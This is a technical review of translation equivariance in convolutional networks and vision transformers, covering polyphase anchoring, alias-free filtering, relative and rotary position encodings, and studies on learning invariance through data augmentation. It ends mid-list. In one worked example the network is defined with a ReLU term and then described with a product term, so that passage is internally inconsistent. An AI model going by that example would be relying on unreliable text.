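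Shifman and Weiss apply the same principle to the input image and leave the network unchanged. Their method scores every possible crop of a photograph with a fixed formula and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the classifier. A crop gets the same score wherever it lies in the photograph, so the formula doesn't have to find the object and can even be a comparison with a random pattern. For cyclic shifts by whole pixels, this gives 100% consistency without retraining. For crop shifts, which can move the best crop out of the picture, it raised the one-pixel consistency of ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, from 97.92% to 99.44%. The network's accuracy fell sharply, from 83.47% to 78.93%.

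### Preventing aliasing in the nonlinear steps

The polyphase guarantee holds only for shifts by whole pixels. A slight turn of the camera can move the scene by half a pixel, which changes the pixel values instead of just moving them. Alias-free convolutional networks, which Hagay Michaeli and colleagues introduced in 2023, also cover these fractional shifts. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) explains the principles and applies them to transformers.

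The approach treats the pixels as samples of a smooth picture with no detail too fine for the pixel grid. Shifting by any distance, whole or fractional, means moving the smooth picture and sampling it again. Every layer must then give the same result whether the shift comes before or after it, as convolutions already do. Before subsampling, the network converts the feature map to frequencies, removes those the coarser grid cannot represent, and converts it back. Normalisation layers, which rescale features to keep training stable, can create new fine detail if they rescale each position by its own factor, so the alias-free version uses one scale for the whole layer.

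To apply a nonlinear function, the network interpolates the features onto a finer grid, applies the function there, removes the frequencies that the original grid cannot hold, and returns to that grid. This is exact if the finer grid can hold every frequency the function produces. A polynomial of degree m multiplies the highest frequency by at most m, so a fine enough grid can hold them all. ReLU has a sharp corner at zero that produces arbitrarily high frequencies, which no finite grid can fully hold, so the 2023 networks use polynomials.

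The finer grid is necessary even with polynomials. After ideal blurring and subsampling, squaring the features keeps the pooled sums of an image and its shifted copy equal, but cubing them generally does not, although Chaman and Dokmanić state that any whole power does. In the earlier example with the ideal filter, the squares add up to 1 for both signals, while the cubes add up to 1 for the single spike and 1/2 for its shifted copy.

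The alias-free network is 100% consistent under cyclic shifts, though the proof does not extend to crop shifts. In a comparison by Shifman and Weiss on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, it was right 74.91% of the time, against 76.74% for ResNet-50 and 78.29% for ConvNeXt-T, a more recent convolutional design. With so few photographs, each figure is uncertain by more than a percentage point. The extra interpolation also adds computing time, because doubling the resolution in both directions means applying the nonlinear function at four times as many positions.

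Michaeli and Soudry compare the alias-free and polyphase approaches by adding each to the same small transformer. Under whole-pixel cyclic shifts, consistency on ImageNet was 100% for the polyphase version and 99.5% for the alias-free one. Under half-pixel shifts, it was 94.0% for the polyphase version, 99.4% for the alias-free one and 89.8% for the unmodified model. Accuracy was 81.3%, 81.8% and 82.0%, respectively. The alias-free version fell short of 100% consistency because it uses GELU, the transformer's usual nonlinear function, instead of polynomials. Michaeli and Soudry accepted this small loss because polynomials made the transformer much less accurate.

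## How it is built into vision transformers

A standard vision transformer loses translation equivariance in two places, its fixed patch grid and its absolute position encoding, and most methods for restoring it address one or both.

### The patch grid

Cutting an image into 16-by-16-pixel patches and multiplying each patch by the same learned matrix is equivalent to a convolution with a 16-pixel kernel and a stride of 16. A shift moves whole patches onto whole patches only if it is a multiple of 16 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which is true of one in 256 two-dimensional shifts.

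As an example of the other shifts, suppose the row of pixels (0, 3, 1, 0, 2, 0, 0, 4) is cut into patches of four, and the learned matrix computes a single feature with the weights (2, 1, 0, 0). The patches (0, 3, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0, 4) have the features 3 and 4. A cyclic shift by one pixel to the right turns the row into (4, 0, 3, 1, 0, 2, 0, 0). Its patches, (4, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 2, 0, 0), are both new, and their features are 8 and 2. Global average pooling does not remove the change, because the average rises from 3.5 to 5. A shift by four pixels would only have swapped the two original patches.

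Shifting a photograph horizontally by one pixel replaces 16 of the 256 pixels in each patch, and the other 240 are multiplied by different weights. Only patches that look the same after the shift, such as those showing plain sky, keep their features.

Some transformers have other grids besides the patch grid. *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) starts with patches of 4 by 4 pixels and saves computation by letting each patch attend only to others in the same window of 7 by 7 patches. At three later points the network merges each group of 2 by 2 patches into one, which brings the total stride to 32 pixels. The windows span 28 pixels at first, then 56, 112 and 224. A cyclic shift keeps all these grids aligned only if it is a multiple of 224 pixels, the full width of the usual input image. The "shifted windows" in the paper's subtitle refer to the window grid, not the image, which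 the network moves by half a window in every other layer so that information can cross between windows.

### Absolute position encoding

Position vectors cause trouble even when the image moves by a whole number of patches. Let vᵢ be the vector that describes the content of the patch at position i, and let eᵢ be the position vector that the network adds to it. The query of this patch is W(vᵢ + eᵢ) and the key of the patch at position j is U(vⱼ + eⱼ), where W and U are learned matrices. Their inner product is

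Wvᵢ·Uvⱼ + Wvᵢ·Ueⱼ + Weᵢ·Uvⱼ + Weᵢ·Ueⱼ.

Only the first term depends on content alone. When the picture moves by one patch, the contents move but the position vectors stay where they are, so the other three terms generally change. The values change too, because they contain the position vectors.

*Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer* (Heo, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes two common ways to choose these vectors. The network can learn an independent vector for each position, or a formula can set the vector's entries to sines and cosines of the position's coordinates. Both methods leave the extra terms in place.

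### Encoding offsets instead of positions

Relative encodings leave the patch vectors alone and bring position in only where a query meets a key. In Swin, the attention formula becomes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d + B)V,

where d is the number of entries in each key. The number that B adds for a pair of patches comes from a learned table with one entry per offset. In a window of 7 by 7 patches, offsets run from −6 to 6 in each direction, so the table has 13 × 13 = 169 entries, which serve all 2,401 ordered pairs of patches. A patch and its right-hand neighbour use the same entry wherever they lie in the window. Transformers run several attention computations, called heads, side by side in each layer, and each head has its own table.

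A second method needs no table. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, introduced attention with linear biases (ALiBi) for language models, which lowers the score of a query and a key in proportion to the distance between them. Fuller, Millard and Green (2023), in *CROMA*, adapted it to satellite images by measuring straight-line distance on the patch grid. As *ViT Registers and Fractal ViT* (2026) writes it, the score for a query at (i, j) and a key at (k, l) is

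q·k/√d − m √((i − k)² + (j − l)²).

The slope m is fixed in advance and differs between heads. With eight heads, Press and colleagues use 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256, so some heads attend mostly to nearby patches and others to the whole image. A key three patches across and four down from the query is at distance 5, so a slope of 1/2 gives a penalty of 2.5. This multiplies the patch's weight by about 0.08 relative to an equally well-matched patch at distance zero.

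Distance contains less information than offset, because patches three places to the left and three places to the right receive the same penalty. Fuller and colleagues call their encoding invariant to both translation and rotation, and consider both properties desirable for overhead images. The rotation invariance applies only to the arrangement of the patches, since rotating an image also rotates the pixels inside each patch.

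### Rotary encoding

*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced rotary position encoding (RoPE), which also started in language models. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. The rotation does not change the lengths of the vectors.

To see why the score depends only on the offset, take a single pair and let R(a) be the matrix that rotates the plane by the angle a. Two successive rotations add their angles, so R(a)R(b) = R(a + b), and transposing a rotation matrix reverses the rotation, so R(a)ᵀ = R(−a). RoPE replaces a query q at position n with R(nθ)q and a key k at position m with R(mθ)k, where θ is the angle per step. Their inner product is

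(R(nθ)q)ᵀ R(mθ)k = qᵀ R(−nθ) R(mθ)k = qᵀ R((m − n)θ)k.

The positions n and m now appear only as the offset m − n. A full query has many pairs, each with its own θ. The total score is the sum of the scores for each pair, so it also depends only on the offset.

For example, let the query and the key both be (1, 0) and let θ be 20 degrees. At positions 2 and 5, RoPE rotates them by 40 and 100 degrees, and their inner product is the cosine of 60 degrees, or 0.5. At positions 7 and 10, the angles are 140 and 200 degrees, and the inner product is again 0.5. With only one frequency, the score would repeat after 18 steps, so RoPE combines fast rotations with slow ones.

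Adding an image's two coordinates into one angle does not work because all positions with the same sum x + y would receive the same encoding, as *A Circular Argument* (van de Geijn, Lüddecke and colleagues, 2025) notes. The usual solution, axial RoPE, rotates half of the pairs according to x and the other half according to y. The score still depends only on the offset, but it is now a function of the horizontal offset plus a function of the vertical offset, which limits the patterns a head can express. For a given query and key content, the scores at offsets (1, 1) and (−1, −1) must have the same sum as those at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so a head cannot score both neighbours on one diagonal above both neighbours on the other.

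Heo and colleagues remove this limit with mixed RoPE, which rotates each pair by the angle αx + βy and lets the network learn α and β for every pair. For patches offset by Δx horizontally and Δy vertically, the proof above still holds with (m − n)θ replaced by αΔx + βΔy. When β = −α, position affects the pair's score equally for all patches along one diagonal and differently for other patches. The extra frequencies add only about 0.01% to the parameters of ViT-B, the base-size vision transformer.

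The proof requires rotations that commute, meaning their order does not matter. Rotations within one plane commute, but rotations in three or more dimensions generally do not. LieRE, a recent method that learns rotations of the whole vector, therefore does not guarantee that attention scores depend only on the offset. Van de Geijn and colleagues show that LieRE reduces to mixed RoPE if its rotations must commute.

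### What relative encodings secure

With any of these encodings, shifting the picture by a whole number of patches leaves the attention score between any two patches unchanged, provided both stay in the frame. The values also carry no explicit position information, so on an unbounded grid the attention layer's output would shift with the picture.

When an image shifts, some patches leave the frame and others enter. If each patch attends only to a neighbourhood around itself, this affects only the outputs near the border in a single layer, so equivariance is exact away from the borders. With global attention, the softmax divides by a sum over all the patches in the frame, so the new patches can affect every output from the first layer on, and equivariance is only approximate even away from the borders.

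Cyclic shifts avoid the loss of patches, but they change the offsets between patches that wrap around the edge and those that don't. Ding, Soselia and colleagues (2023), in *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers*, list Swin's position bias among the components that break equivariance, whereas Michaeli and Soudry say that relative encodings preserve it at the level of patches. The disagreement seems to concern the edges of the image. In a row of four patches numbered 0 to 3, the offset from the first to the last is 3. After a cyclic shift by one patch, these two are at positions 1 and 0, so the offset is −1, which has a different value in the bias table. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues fix this by taking offsets modulo the number of patches, so that −1 counts as 3. Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO saw*, similarly let ALiBi distances wrap around the edges.

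No position encoding can repair the patch grid, because the contents of the patches change before any attention layer receives them.

### Moving the image to fit the grid

Ding and colleagues adapt polyphase selection, which made strided convolutional networks invariant to cyclic shifts, to the patch grid. Their method, polyphase anchoring, moves the image before the network cuts it:

1. For patches of s by s pixels, sort the pixels into s² groups, each containing every s-th pixel in both directions from a different starting point.
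2. Find the group with the largest norm.
3. Shift the image cyclically so that this group lands on the top left corners of the patches.
4. Cut the patches and apply the learned matrix as usual.

In the row (0, 3, 1, 0, 2, 0, 0, 4) from the earlier example, the four groups are (0, 2), (3, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 4). The last has the largest norm, so the row moves three places to the left and becomes (0, 2, 0, 0, 4, 0, 3, 1). Its patches have the features 2 and 8. In the shifted row (4, 0, 3, 1, 0, 2, 0, 0), the first group has the largest norm and already lies on the corners, so the row stays in place. Its patches have the same features in the opposite order, 8 and 2, so the average is 5 for both rows.

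The step works equally well before window attention if s is the window size. Adaptive polyphase sampling computes a convolution or attention at every position and then discards most of the results, but this step avoids that because it comes before the strided operation. Ding and colleagues also replace the position encoding with a depthwise convolution, which applies a small kernel to each feature separately and gives each patch information about its neighbours. Circular padding makes this convolution equivariant to cyclic shifts at the edges as well.

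The experiments compared models with and without anchoring, all trained from scratch on ImageNet. The models were two sizes of the standard vision transformer and Twins, which combines window attention with attention to a coarse sample of the whole image. Each model and its anchored counterpart used the same training settings.

| Model | Accuracy, unshifted | Consistency | Accuracy, random shifts | Accuracy, worst of 30 shifts |
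|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 75.52% | 86.61% | 74.98% | 53.80% |
| ViT-S, anchored | 76.37% | 100% | 76.37% | 76.20% |
| ViT-B | 73.85% | 85.60% | 73.01% | 53.20% |
| ViT-B, anchored | 74.62% | 100% | 74.62% | 74.40% |
| Twins-B | 80.57% | 91.25% | 79.90% | 62.40% |
| Twins-B, anchored | 80.59% | 100% | 80.59% | 80.78% |

The abstract describes Twins' accuracy as falling from 80.57% to 62.40% when an image moves "by just a few pixels". The shifts ranged up to 15 pixels, and the lower figure is a worst case, found by trying 30 shifts on each of 2,000 images and using the most damaging one. Random shifts of up to 15 pixels lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. When the attack was limited to one shift for a whole batch of 64 images, accuracy was 73.86%. Twins is therefore fairly stable under a typical small shift, but for many images some small shift leads to a wrong answer.

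### Comparing every possible cut

Rojas-Gomez and colleagues choose the grid by looking at the patch features instead of the raw pixels. Their adaptive tokenization cuts the image in every possible way, applies the learned matrix to each version, and keeps the one whose features score highest under a function that ignores cyclic shifts. They use a norm for this. For the two rows in the example, the candidates are:

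| Pixels before the first cut | Features, original row | Sum of squares | Features, shifted row | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 4 | 25 | 8, 2 | 68 |
| 1 | 7, 0 | 49 | 3, 4 | 25 |
| 2 | 2, 4 | 20 | 7, 0 | 49 |
| 3 | 2, 8 | 68 | 2, 4 | 20 |

Both rows produce the same four sets of features, but the order of the sets and the order of features within each set differ. This holds for every input, because shifting the image by one pixel and then cutting it after m pixels gives the same patches as cutting the original at a neighbouring position. The highest-scoring set is therefore the same for an image and its shifted copy, unless two sets tie. This method and polyphase anchoring choose the same cut in the example, but they may choose different cuts for other inputs.

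The other grids in a Swin-type model need similar treatment. For window attention, the method computes the average size of the patch vectors in each window, and does this for every possible placement of the windows. The averages add up to the same total for every placement, so comparing placements requires a function such as the sum of squares, which favours placements that concentrate large vectors in a few windows. Patch merging is a strided convolution, so adaptive polyphase sampling with a blur can replace it.

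Rojas-Gomez and colleagues applied these changes to four models: Swin, its revision SwinV2, CvT, which includes convolutions, and MViTv2, which reduces resolution in stages. Each cell of the table gives the ImageNet result before and after the changes. The crop-shift results and the accuracies come from networks trained separately from those in the cyclic column.

| Model | Consistency, cyclic shifts | Consistency, crop shifts | Accuracy |
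|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 86.68% → 99.98% | 92.41% → 93.24% | 81.18% → 81.60% |
| SwinV2-T | 87.68% → 99.98% | 93.24% → 94.04% | 81.76% → 82.10% |
| CvT-13 | 86.87% → 100% | 92.80% → 93.41% | 81.59% → 81.48% |
| MViTv2-T | 90.03% → 100% | 93.88% → 94.08% | 82.21% → 82.40% |

The guarantee removes nearly every label change under cyclic shifts, but only 3% to 12% of the changes under crop shifts. A crop shift adds a strip of new pixels at the edge, which can change the chosen grid because the selection rule depends on the whole image. The ImageNet results come from a single training run per model, so accuracy differences of a few tenths of a point are hard to interpret.

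On CIFAR-10, with five runs per model, the gains were larger. Under ordinary shifts with black padding, Swin-T's consistency rose from 86.35% to 96.00% and its accuracy from 90.11% to 93.50%. Removing any one component from the cyclic version of this model lowered consistency from 100% to between 94.62% and 96.29%, so full consistency depends on all three grids. Only removing the adaptive merging step lowered accuracy noticeably, from 93.39% to 91.67%. That step includes a blur, which also improved accuracy in convolutional networks, so the accuracy gain may not come from exact equivariance.

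The approach also works for segmentation, which labels every pixel, if the network records which grids it chose and moves the labels back at the end. With Swin-T, the share of pixels that kept their label under two cyclic shifts rose from 87.32% to 100%. Under ordinary shifts, it rose only from 93.37% to 93.48%.

Swin-T can cut an image into 4-by-4 patches in 16 ways, and trying them all increased tokenization time from 8 to 36 milliseconds per batch. The modified Swin-T processed 633 images per second, compared with 704 for the original. MViTv2 slowed down most, from 440 images per second to 352.

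### Attention that tolerates fractional shifts

Both methods choose among grids that start on a whole pixel, so their guarantees don't cover half-pixel shifts. The Alias-Free ViT, by Michaeli and Soudry, covers fractional cyclic shifts by using the same kind of filtering as the alias-free convolutional networks, though two parts of a standard vision transformer make this difficult.

The first is again the patch grid. A single blur strong enough to prevent aliasing at a stride of 16 would remove almost all fine detail before the network could use it. The Alias-Free ViT instead builds its patches with a few convolutions of smaller stride and filters the features before each downsampling step. Early layers can then turn fine detail into features that survive the later filters.

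Softmax attention is the other obstacle. A cyclic shift by whole patches only reorders its scores, but a fractional shift changes the patch features' values by sampling them at points between the old ones. Exponentiating the scores creates detail too fine for the patch grid, much as ReLU does, so the softmax denominators depend on where the samples fall.

Michaeli and Soudry therefore start from XCiT, a transformer that uses cross-covariance attention. This operation compares features with features instead of positions with positions. With N patches and D features, ordinary attention computes the N-by-N matrix QKᵀ, while cross-covariance attention computes the D-by-D matrix KᵀQ. Its output is

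V softmax(K̂ᵀQ̂/τ),

where K̂ and Q̂ are K and Q with each feature rescaled to unit length over all positions, and τ is a learned number.

Each entry of KᵀQ multiplies two feature maps position by position and adds up the products. If the maps are (1, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 1, 0), the entry is 2 · 3 = 6. After a shift by one place, they are (0, 1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 1), and the entry is still 6. For fractional shifts, Parseval's theorem shows that the sum of products equals an integral over all frequencies of one map's Fourier transform times the complex conjugate of the other's. A shift by t multiplies both transforms by the same factor e^(iωt) at frequency ω, and this factor cancels against its conjugate, so the entry stays the same.

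The D-by-D matrix is therefore invariant, and the network can safely apply a softmax or any other function to it. Multiplying V by the result gives weighted sums of feature maps. The maps all move with the image and the weights stay fixed, so the output moves too.

In XCiT, a patch cannot attend to another specific patch. The model compensates with small convolutions that pass information between neighbouring patches. These convolutions may also make a position encoding unnecessary. Removing the position encoding from the smallest XCiT raised ImageNet accuracy slightly, from 70.4% to 70.7%, and the Alias-Free ViT doesn't use one.

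Michaeli and Soudry tested worst-case accuracy over 169 cyclic shifts of up to six pixels in each direction. The ordinary small XCiT's accuracy fell by 11.1 percentage points to 70.9%. The alias-free version lost half a point and the polyphase version lost nothing, and both scored 81.3%. On a grid of half-pixel steps up to three pixels, the ordinary, alias-free and polyphase models scored 71.3%, 81.1% and 78.2%. This grid is an easier test for the polyphase model, because shifts that differ by whole pixels give the same result, leaving only four distinct cases.

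Two further tests avoided wraparound, but the theory covers neither. One moved a crop window by up to six pixels. The other moved the image by up to one pixel, in steps of a sixth of a pixel, by blending neighbouring pixels. The alias-free model had the best worst-case accuracy in both, ahead of its own baseline, the polyphase version, CvT-13, Swin-T and ViT-B. ViT-B lost the most accuracy under crop shifts but did better than Swin, CvT and the ordinary XCiT under fractional shifts, so sensitivity to whole-pixel shifts does not predict sensitivity to smaller ones.

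This filtering is slow. Training the small alias-free model took 487 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 69 for the baseline and 98 for the polyphase version. Most of the extra time goes into converting features to frequencies and back, which current processors handle inefficiently.

Results on smaller datasets are mixed, although built-in equivariance should help most when training data are scarce. Michaeli and Soudry trained two sizes of the model from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs in 100 classes) and Stanford Cars (photographs of cars labelled by model). The alias-free version was less accurate than the baseline in all six comparisons, by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points. When the small model started from ImageNet weights instead, the alias-free version was more accurate than the baseline on all three datasets, by 0.2 to 0.4 points.

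Rojas-Gomez and colleagues, by contrast, found a gain of more than three points for Swin-T on CIFAR-10. They trained their networks for 100 epochs (passes through the training set), and their baseline reached about 90%. The XCiT models trained for 1,000 epochs, and the small baseline reached 98.3%. XCiT also has built-in convolutions. The longer training and the convolutions may have left little for exact equivariance to improve, but the two studies differ in too many ways to separate these explanations.

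## The case for learning it from data and augmentation

Building equivariance into a network takes special layers and often much more computing time, and the guarantee covers only the kind of shift the designer had in mind. Many researchers would rather leave the architecture alone because they think a network that sees enough variety in training will learn the useful invariances. A large photo collection already shows dogs in many positions, and augmentation can add shifted copies where it doesn't. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, point out that augmentation works for any transformation a program can apply to an image, whereas equivariance to a new kind of transformation requires a new architecture.

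### Augmentation as averaging the loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number L(f(x), y) that grows with the error of the output f(x) on an image x with label y. With augmentation, the training program applies a random shift T each time it uses an image, and keeps the label. Chen and colleagues show that this amounts to minimising

(1/n) Σᵢ E_T[L(f(T xᵢ), yᵢ)],

where i runs over the n training images and E_T is the average over all the shifts the program can draw. Shifts of up to four pixels in each direction give 81 terms per image. The program computes only one of these terms at a time, but because it picks them at random, its steps point in the right direction on average.

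Averaging the loss over shifted copies of each image makes better use of limited data. The loss on a small set of animal photographs depends partly on which animals they show and partly on where the animals stand. If every position is equally likely and has no bearing on the label, averaging over all shifts removes the chance variation due to position. Chen and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, averaging never increases the variance of the loss estimate. In their test with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, random crops and flips helped most when they trained on only half the data.

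Real photographs satisfy the assumption only approximately. Averaging still reduces variance, but it also introduces bias because the network trains on pictures that would rarely occur. Chen and colleagues conclude that augmentation can do harm if the bias outweighs the reduction in variance.

### What the average leaves open

The formula averages the loss rather than the network's output. Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020) stress in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* that minimising a symmetric loss does not in general produce a symmetric function.

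They prove one exception, for linear models with a strictly convex loss. Shifting the weights of such a model leaves the averaged loss unchanged. If the best weights differed between positions, a shifted copy would be equally good, and by strict convexity the average of the two would have a lower loss, which is a contradiction. The best weights must therefore be the same for every pixel. This makes the model invariant to cyclic shifts, but it also means the model can respond only to the total brightness of a picture.

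A single nonlinear unit is enough to break the result. Suppose an image is a ring of four pixels, numbered 0 to 3, and a network computes

f(x) = x₀ + x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + max(0, x₀ + x₁ − 1.5).

Suppose a network outputs the sum of the pixel values plus half the product of pixels 0 and 1, and the training images each contain one white pixel of value 1, at every possible position. The product is zero for all of them, so the output is always 1. For an image with two neighbouring white pixels, however, the output is 2.5 if they are at positions 0 and 1, and 2 anywhere else. Augmented training cannot correct this, because the product term contributes nothing to the loss or its gradient on any shifted copy of a training image. Augmentation constrains the network only on the training images and their shifted copies, and its behaviour on other images depends on how it generalises. In CIFAR-10 experiments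 by Azulay and Weiss, augmentation mainly increased invariance for images prepared in the same way as the training images.

Even on images like those in training, a low loss requires only the right answer at each position, which the network can reach in different ways. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) trained a five-layer perceptron on handwritten digits with random cyclic shifts by thirds of the image width, and compared it with a version that had invariance to these shifts built into its first layer. Accuracy was almost the same, at 96.2% for the learned version and 96.6% for the built-in one. But when a digit moved, the learned version's raw class scores changed considerably, while the built-in version's did not change. The learned version's map of influential pixels also failed to move exactly with the digit, scoring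 0.57 on a scale where 1 means an exact match. Moskalev and colleagues infer that the perceptron had learned separate features for each position.

They then added a penalty for changes in the class scores. This almost eliminated the changes and raised the similarity of the maps to 0.95, but accuracy fell to 93.1%. They argue that accuracy fell because the easiest way for a network to reduce the penalty is to become less sensitive to every change in its input, including the differences between digits.

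None of this refutes the case for learning from data, because its supporters only need networks to behave well on realistic images. Experiments can test whether they do.

### Shifted digits and cropped photographs

In *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kauderer-Abrams (2018) compared the effects of training data and architecture. The images were MNIST digits in a black frame of 40 by 40 pixels, which left room to shift each digit by up to 10 pixels in every direction. One training set held 50,000 centred digits. The other held four randomly shifted copies of each of 12,500 digits, so it was the same size and any advantage had to come from the shifts. Kauderer-Abrams measured sensitivity as the distance between a network's outputs for the centred and the shifted digit, divided by the typical distance between outputs for different classes. A value of 1 means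 that shifting the digit changes the output as much as changing its class typically does.

Several small convolutional networks, with one or two convolutional layers and different amounts of pooling, reached 98% to 99% accuracy. Every network trained on shifted digits was much less sensitive to shifts than every network trained on centred digits, even when the first had one convolutional layer and no pooling and the second had two convolutional and two pooling layers. Depth reduced sensitivity only when the training digits were shifted.

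Kauderer-Abrams concludes that augmentation matters most and architecture comes second. But the main experiment didn't test global average pooling, the architectural choice that should matter most. All of its networks had a fully connected layer after the convolutions. In the network without pooling layers, the convolutional features should move with the digit, so nearly all of its sensitivity to shifts must come from the fully connected part. The experiment shows that training data can make up for a missing inductive bias, but not that the bias would have been useless.

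In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) trained ResNet-18, which uses global average pooling, on full-size ImageNet photographs with different augmentations and tested it on ordinary centre crops. The most common augmentation, the random resized crop, cuts out a region covering 8% to 100% of the picture and stretches it to the input size, which changes both position and scale. To separate the two effects, they also trained with each change alone.

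| Augmentation in training | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.49% |
| Centre crop of random size | 67.84% |
| Crop of fixed size at a random place | 67.93% |
| Random translation by up to 30% | 69.14% |
| Random translation and random size | 69.30% |
| Random resized crop | 70.05% |

Translation alone accounts for 5.65 of the 6.56 points that the random resized crop adds. This is surprising because the network's convolutions should already handle translation. One reason may be that object position varies little in ImageNet. Bouchacourt and colleagues located the main object in each training picture and found that its size varied widely, but its centre was usually near the middle of the frame.

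The gain in accuracy does not prove that the network became invariant, because crops also help in other ways. *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (2022) reports an experiment with ten CIFAR-10 photographs, one from each class. The network was trained on some rotated versions of each photograph and tested on others. Adding random crops to training greatly improved accuracy, even though no test images were cropped.

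Bouchacourt and colleagues measured invariance directly. They compared d, the distance between the features of a picture and its shifted copy, with b, the distance between the features of two unrelated pictures. Their score, (b − d)/b, is 1 for perfect invariance. By this measure, a trained vision transformer was slightly more invariant to translation than a trained ResNet-18. Training raised both models' scores, and standard augmentation raised ResNet-18's only a little further. They conclude that invariance comes mainly from the data, more than from augmentation or architecture.

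The comparison between architectures is weaker evidence than it looks. The transformer was a large model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet, while ResNet-18 is small and reached 70%, so size and quality of training may explain the difference. The transformer also scored higher for invariance than ResNet-18 before training, when neither could recognise anything. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) notes that an untrained network can give invariant predictions because it is insensitive to its input. In a separate test for equivariance, the untrained ResNet-18 responded to translation in a predictable way and the untrained transformer did not, as their designs would suggest.

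More varied augmentation did not always improve accuracy. When Bouchacourt and colleagues changed the random resized crop to favour very small regions, accuracy fell to 63.74%, about the same as without augmentation. Even the standard crop lowered accuracy for 12.3% of classes on average, and by 22 points for "cassette player". These losses may be examples of the bias that Chen and colleagues describe, but the affected classes had no obvious feature in common.

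### Equivariance in trained networks

Comparing two networks cannot separate architecture from size and training. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, examined 410 trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks, transformers and multilayer perceptrons. Their measure uses very small shifts. If Tₜ moves an image by a distance t, which can be a fraction of a pixel, the Lie derivative of a network f at the image x is

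d/dt [T₋ₜ f(Tₜ x)], evaluated at t = 0.

One shifts the image by a small amount t, runs the network, shifts the output back, and measures how fast the result changes as t grows. For an equivariant network, the result does not depend on t, so the derivative is zero. A classifier's scores have no position, so they do not need to be shifted back. If moving a picture by 0.1 pixels raises a score from 5.00 to 5.03, the derivative for that score is about 0.3 per pixel. Gruver and colleagues average the squared derivatives over outputs and images to get the local equivariance error.

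The derivative obeys the chain rule, so it splits into one contribution from each layer. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from downsampling and nonlinear functions. In transformers and perceptrons, the largest contribution came from cutting the image into patches, and the rest came from the other nonlinear layers. Aliasing therefore affects both families, which explains why convolution gives less of an advantage than one might expect.

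More accurate models tended to have lower equivariance errors. Among models of similar accuracy, Gruver and colleagues found no significant difference between convolutional networks and other models. Two other measures, with shifts of up to 10 pixels, showed similar trends. Zhang's blur lowered the error of a ResNet-50, but larger models, more training data and better training methods could lower it further. For example, the error of ResNeXt-50, a close relative of ResNet-50, fell when researchers changed only its training. Much of the benefit of the new training method came from blending pairs of images or pasting part of one into another, which has no obvious connection with shifts.

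The correlation across 410 models does not show whether equivariance makes networks accurate or whether good training produces both. The examples with a fixed architecture are stronger evidence that training alone can reduce equivariance error. But learned equivariance does not carry over fully to new images. Gruver and colleagues found larger errors on test images than on training images, and still larger ones on medical images. The gap was similar for convolutional networks and transformers.

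A classifier's output can also hide differences in the layers before it. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, measured equivariance in intermediate layers by comparing the feature maps of a shifted image with the shifted feature maps of the original. They used the correlation between the maps instead of the more common cosine similarity, which rises with the features' mean. For example, the maps (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0, and adding 10 to every value raises it to 0.995 but leaves their correlation at −1.

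With this measure, Bruintjes and colleagues tested several augmentations on a ResNet-44 trained on CIFAR-10. Random crops raised equivariance in the middle and late layers as well as at the end, so the network did not just learn to correct for shifts in its last layer. RandAugment, which applies a random selection of preset image changes, had a similar effect. Horizontal flips and pasting parts of one image into another made no clear difference, except that pasting lowered equivariance in the middle layers.

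They also compared six networks trained on ImageNet. The four convolutional networks had more translation equivariance in their early and middle layers than the vision transformer and the multilayer perceptron. Accuracy had an almost perfect rank correlation with equivariance at the output and a weaker one with equivariance in the early and middle layers, although six networks are too few for a firm conclusion. Together with the results of Gruver and colleagues, this suggests that architecture clearly affects equivariance in the early layers, but that training can largely make up for the difference by the output.

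Gruver and colleagues measured equivariance error at the output and found less of it in larger models. Bruintjes and colleagues found that wider versions of a network were less equivariant in their intermediate layers but just as invariant at the output, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict. A wide network may have room for separate detectors for different positions, whereas a narrow one has to reuse the same detectors.

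In *SEIS*, Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) scored equivariance by how well a linear map can relate the spatial patterns in a layer's features before and after a transformation. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with and without small random rotations, shifts and changes of scale. In the deepest layers, this augmentation raised equivariance from about 0.45 to 0.62 and invariance from about 0.28 to 0.41. Among networks trained on ImageNet, they found less invariance in a vision transformer (0.03 to 0.06) than in the last layers of a ResNet-101 (0.14), the opposite of the ranking by Bouchacourt and colleagues. The two studies used different transformations. They also measured different features: Lin and colleagues used those of individual patches, which should change when the picture moves, while Bouchacourt and colleagues used a single vector for the whole image.

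### Architectures and augmentations compared

Gunasekar varied architecture and augmentation together on the CIFAR images in their 48-by-48 frames, again testing all 289 positions. Gunasekar enlarged the framed images to 224 by 224 pixels, trained every network from scratch for 1,600 epochs, and reported the median of three runs.

The comparison includes three versions of ResNet-18: one with batch normalization, one with group normalization, and one with Zhang's blur. The other two networks are CaiT, a vision transformer, and ResMLP, a multilayer perceptron that works on patches. All five have between 11 and 18 million weights. Gunasekar trained each with four augmentation pipelines:

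- no augmentation;
- basic augmentation, which flips pictures at random and moves them by up to four pixels in each direction;
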